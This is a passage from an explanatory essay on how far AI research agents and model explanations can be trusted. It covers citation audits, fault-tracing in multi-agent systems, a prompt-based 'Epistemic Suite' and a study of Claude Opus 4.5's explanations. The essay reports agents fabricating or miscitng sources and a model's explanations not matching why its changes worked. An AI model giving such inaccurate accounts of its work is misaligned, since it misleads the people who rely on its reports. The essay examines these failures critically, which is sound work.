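Some of these failures come from strict scoring. The judge marked a claim as unsupported if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the matter uncertain. A citation at the end of a passage also had to support every uncited sentence before it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes a range of 78% to 94% for citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench, which supplied some of Onweller and colleagues' questions. Differences in the models and scoring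 rules probably both contribute to the gap.

Invented references are a separate problem, and in some fields a small one. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports an audit of 4,863 citations from biomedical research agents, in which only 0.7% of the identifiers did not exist. But 15.9% of the real papers did not support the claims attached to them. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support elsewhere in the papers. Even so, a reader who checked only that each paper existed would have missed almost all of these errors.

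A claim with a bad citation may still be true. In many research systems, several agents search and take notes, and an orchestrator coordinates them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces where faults enter as information passes between them. In the two systems built on stronger models, the earlier agents' main fault was making things up, while the orchestrator's was citing badly. The system built on smaller models made things up at every stage. When the orchestrator is at fault, a claim can come from a sound source but lose its citation on the way to the report.

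A good citation doesn't show that the claim is true either. If B cited a wartime pamphlet that described a Russian invasion, the citation would be accurate even though the invasion never happened. The citation is useful because a reader can find the pamphlet, see who wrote it and when, and decide how much to believe it.

### The Epistemic Suite

*The Epistemic Suite* (Kelly, 2025) proposes a set of questions for readers who might otherwise accept an answer because it sounds right. Its twenty "lenses" are each designed to expose a particular fault. The Confidence Laundering Detector is for spotting uncertainty presented as certainty, the Narrative Coherence Calibrator is for stories that are too neat, and the Power Signature Mapper is for evidence that comes from a narrow group of institutions. Five of the lenses limit the use of the others. One of these, for example, is used to check whether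 the user has agreed to have their beliefs criticised.

To use the Suite, a person pastes its instructions into a conversation with a model and asks for one or more lenses. For each fault, the model should quote the passage, explain in a sentence why it fits the lens and rate the signal as weak, moderate or strong. It should not decide whether the passage is true. Kelly wants people to examine how an answer came to look convincing before they judge its content. He wants them to stop when two consecutive rounds of questions have not changed their interpretation.

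The first lens would probably flag B's statement "The war began because Russia attacked first", because it is categorical and unsourced. But every line of A is also categorical and unsourced, and A's dates are all correct. The model is instructed not to flag reasonable certainty about well-established matters. Following that rule requires determining which matters are well established, so the Suite has to address questions of fact earlier than Kelly suggests.

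Kelly recommends a technique that looks more promising, which is to change or remove the evidence for a claim and see whether the model's confidence stays the same. Someone could tell the model that no Russian army crossed the border in July 1914 and ask again why the war began. If it still gave a Russian attack as the cause, with the same confidence, that would be a good reason to doubt its explanation. A tester could measure whether this technique flags false answers more often than true ones.

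Kelly reports no error rates or controlled test, and argues that the Suite's effectiveness is not a matter of accuracy but of making hidden assumptions visible and slowing people down. It may well do that, and slowing down can be very valuable before a medical or legal decision. But if the lenses flag true and false answers equally often, the absence of a flag is no reason to believe an answer. Kelly also counts refusing to use the Suite, or suspending it, as a possible success, which makes the method harder to evaluate. A simple trial would give people a mixture of true and false answers, have half the people use the lenses, and compare how many true and false answers each group accepted.

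### When explanation and action come apart

People often trust advice more when the adviser can explain it. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested whether a model's explanations justify that trust. In each of two tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 looked at measurements, stated what it thought the problem was, chose a change and saw the result.

In one task, the model tried to make programs run faster by adjusting how a compiler turned their source code into machine instructions. Its changes helped 72% of the time, but its explanations were right only 41% of the time. For one program, it predicted that a change would reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor fails to find data in its fast memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate hardly moved from 22.2%, so something else must have caused the improvement.

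The pattern reversed in the other task, which was to choose settings for training a small image-recognition network. The explanations were right 90% of the time, and the changes helped 60% of the time. In one round, the model correctly attributed the network's instability to a new training method. It then chose a standard remedy, but the network's error on held-out images rose by about half.

Chacón Sartori suggests that the difference lies in what the model could observe. The processor's measurements show little of what happens inside it, so the model relied on rules of thumb that often work. The training measurements showed the problem directly but didn't show how to fix it. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differed in the number of options and in how much reliable advice the model could have learned from its training text. Chacón Sartori acknowledges this and doesn't claim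 to have isolated the cause. The percentages are also approximate, because an explanation counted as right if the measurement it named moved as predicted, which can happen by coincidence.

The paper's evidence does not show that coherence and correct explanation move in opposite directions, as the paper describes, because Chacón Sartori did not measure coherence. The required format made the model give an orderly chain of reasoning every time, so coherence never varied. Since an orderly explanation accompanied every success and every failure, users could not tell from it whether the change would work.

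Two tasks can't show how common this is. Chacón Sartori replies that one counterexample is enough to refute the assumption that a coherent explanation is always a sign of understanding the causes. That is correct, but many people who trust explanations would claim only that a coherent one is usually such a sign, and testing that claim would take many more tasks.

Chacón Sartori also argues that a model understands what it is doing only if its actions are based on its correct explanations. Philosophers call this the basing relation, and it matters to users even if models understand nothing. Users can't check advice by checking the stated reason if the advice works for a different reason. An engineer who only wants a faster program can time it before and after the change, but one who wants to apply the change to other programs needs to know why it worked. In the example, the measurements had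 already ruled out the model's explanation.
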